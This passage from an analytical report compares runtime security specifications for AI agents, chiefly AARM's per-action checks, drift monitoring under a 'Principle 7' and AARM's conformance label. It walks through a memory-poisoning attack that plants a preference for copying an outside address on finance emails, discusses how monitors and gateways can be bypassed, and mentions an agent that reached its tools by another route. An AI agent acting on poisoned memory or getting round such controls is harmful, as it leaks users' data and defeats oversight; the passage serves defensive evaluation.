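AARM compares each action with the user's request and the current session, whereas Principle 7 compares the agent with its own validated behaviour over weeks or months. Errico's example of an attack that plants a preference for copying an outside address on finance emails shows the difference. Weeks after the attack, Alice might ask the agent to send a routine finance update, and the agent might add the address.

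An AARM system would check that email before it was sent. If the agent had read data labelled confidential during the session and a rule forbade sending such data outside, the system would block the email. If the update contained no labelled data and Alice was allowed to write to outsiders, the email would probably go out. Nothing in the session would differ much from the request. The system would check each later email the same way.

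Under Principle 7, the developer would have built a check on new memory entries, which might have kept the false preference out. If it got past that check, a monitor could detect that the agent, which never copied outsiders during validation, now does so every week. The organisation could then restore an earlier version of the memory. Several emails might have gone out by then, so this monitoring doesn't replace a check before each action. The two controls cover different failures, and AARM explicitly leaves the security of the memory store to others.

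Principle 7 is also much less exact than AARM. It gives no measure of drift and no threshold, so it would be hard to show that an organisation had failed it. Comparing an agent with its validated state requires a usable record of that state. Someone also has to distinguish useful learning from harmful drift, since both can look like change. Monitoring for drift can't detect a harmful tendency that validation missed, because an agent that acts on it hasn't drifted from its validated state.

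The practices that Casper and Mindermann collect vary in how well they suit an untrusted model. Tencent Cloud gives each session its own virtual machine and clears the memory when the session ends, a protection that does not depend on the model behaving well. ByteDance's AgentArmor turns the record of an agent's run into a structured graph that a program can analyse. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework uses auxiliary agents to monitor the main one for drift, but if those agents are language models, they may share the main agent's weaknesses.

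### What a conformance label proves

AARM is the only one of the three runtime specifications with a review scheme for products. Vendors can declare themselves "Aligned", which means only that they are working on the problem. "Conformant" status requires a review against Core or Extended. The vendor must also have real customers using the product, hold a recognised security certification such as ISO 27001, take part in the AARM community and commit to continued benchmarking. At the end of April 2026 the registry listed 42 companies, three of them conformant: Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal.

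The vendor compiles and submits the evidence, and the working group aims to report within 14 days. Evidence chosen by the vendor can show that a component exists without showing that it works well. For example, a screenshot of a rule against outside email proves that the product can store the rule, but not that the rule catches an address written slightly differently or that the agent has no other way to send outside email. The security certification doesn't help much with this because it concerns how the vendor protects its own systems.

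Errico anticipates part of this objection and agrees that a label based on self-attestation would be worthless. Errico originally conducted the reviews in calls that took about half a day. An AI agent now interviews the vendor in about an hour. When a vendor claims a feature, the agent asks which policy and system provide it and who is responsible, and the vendor must support a "yes" with a document or screenshot. The server rejects vague evidence even if the agent accepts it, and members of the working group still review every submission. Errico reports that some vendors who thought they were nearly conformant finished the review with a list of gaps.

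This process is better than a questionnaire, and it follows the logic of runtime assurance because a fixed check and a human decision back up a fallible model. A database rule can easily confirm that a vendor attached a document, but it is much harder to confirm that the document proves the claim, so the working group has to judge that. The group's members include companies that build such products, and one of its chairs wrote the specification. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Technical Working Group*, conformance discussions and decisions take place in the open, which should discourage favouritism. Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders check the conclusions.

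Chris Hughes, another co-chair, argues in Resilient Cyber's *AARM and the Case for Standardizing* that AARM's requirements can be evaluated objectively, unlike most guidance on agents. He is largely right about signatures and about whether a denied action had any effect. His claim is less convincing for R3, because two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an action fits a user's request, and for R7, because each deployment sets its own threshold. Hughes also cites research in which agents followed their policies 48% of the time without a monitor and 93% with one. This supports using a monitor, but it doesn't show that a product with the label does better than a similar product without it.

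None of the nine requirements limits attack success rates or false refusals. Conformance covers the mechanism, but the customer supplies the rules, so a conformant product could be configured to perform as badly as the weakest checker that Aljumaily and colleagues tested or as well as the strictest. The working group's planned work includes benchmarks, which could eventually let buyers compare how well products perform.

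A conformance label also applies to a product, but the protection depends on how the customer installs it. Airia (2026) announced in August that conformance "certifies" that its gateway intercepts every action an agent initiates before the action runs. No gateway can guarantee this by itself, because the customer's network determines whether an agent has another route to its tools, as the agent at PocketOS did.

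The AARM conformance label is still more informative than most of the alternatives. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, and a vendor's promise to follow the OWASP Top 10 commits it to very little. A buyer can use AARM conformance to rule out products that only add instructions to a prompt or that keep no signed records. The buyer can also ask for the conformance report and find out which level and architecture the reviewers examined. AARM's tests can then be repeated on the installed system with its real tools, credentials and network, along with two kinds of test that AARM leaves out: whether the controls can be bypassed, and what happens when the policy engine is offline.
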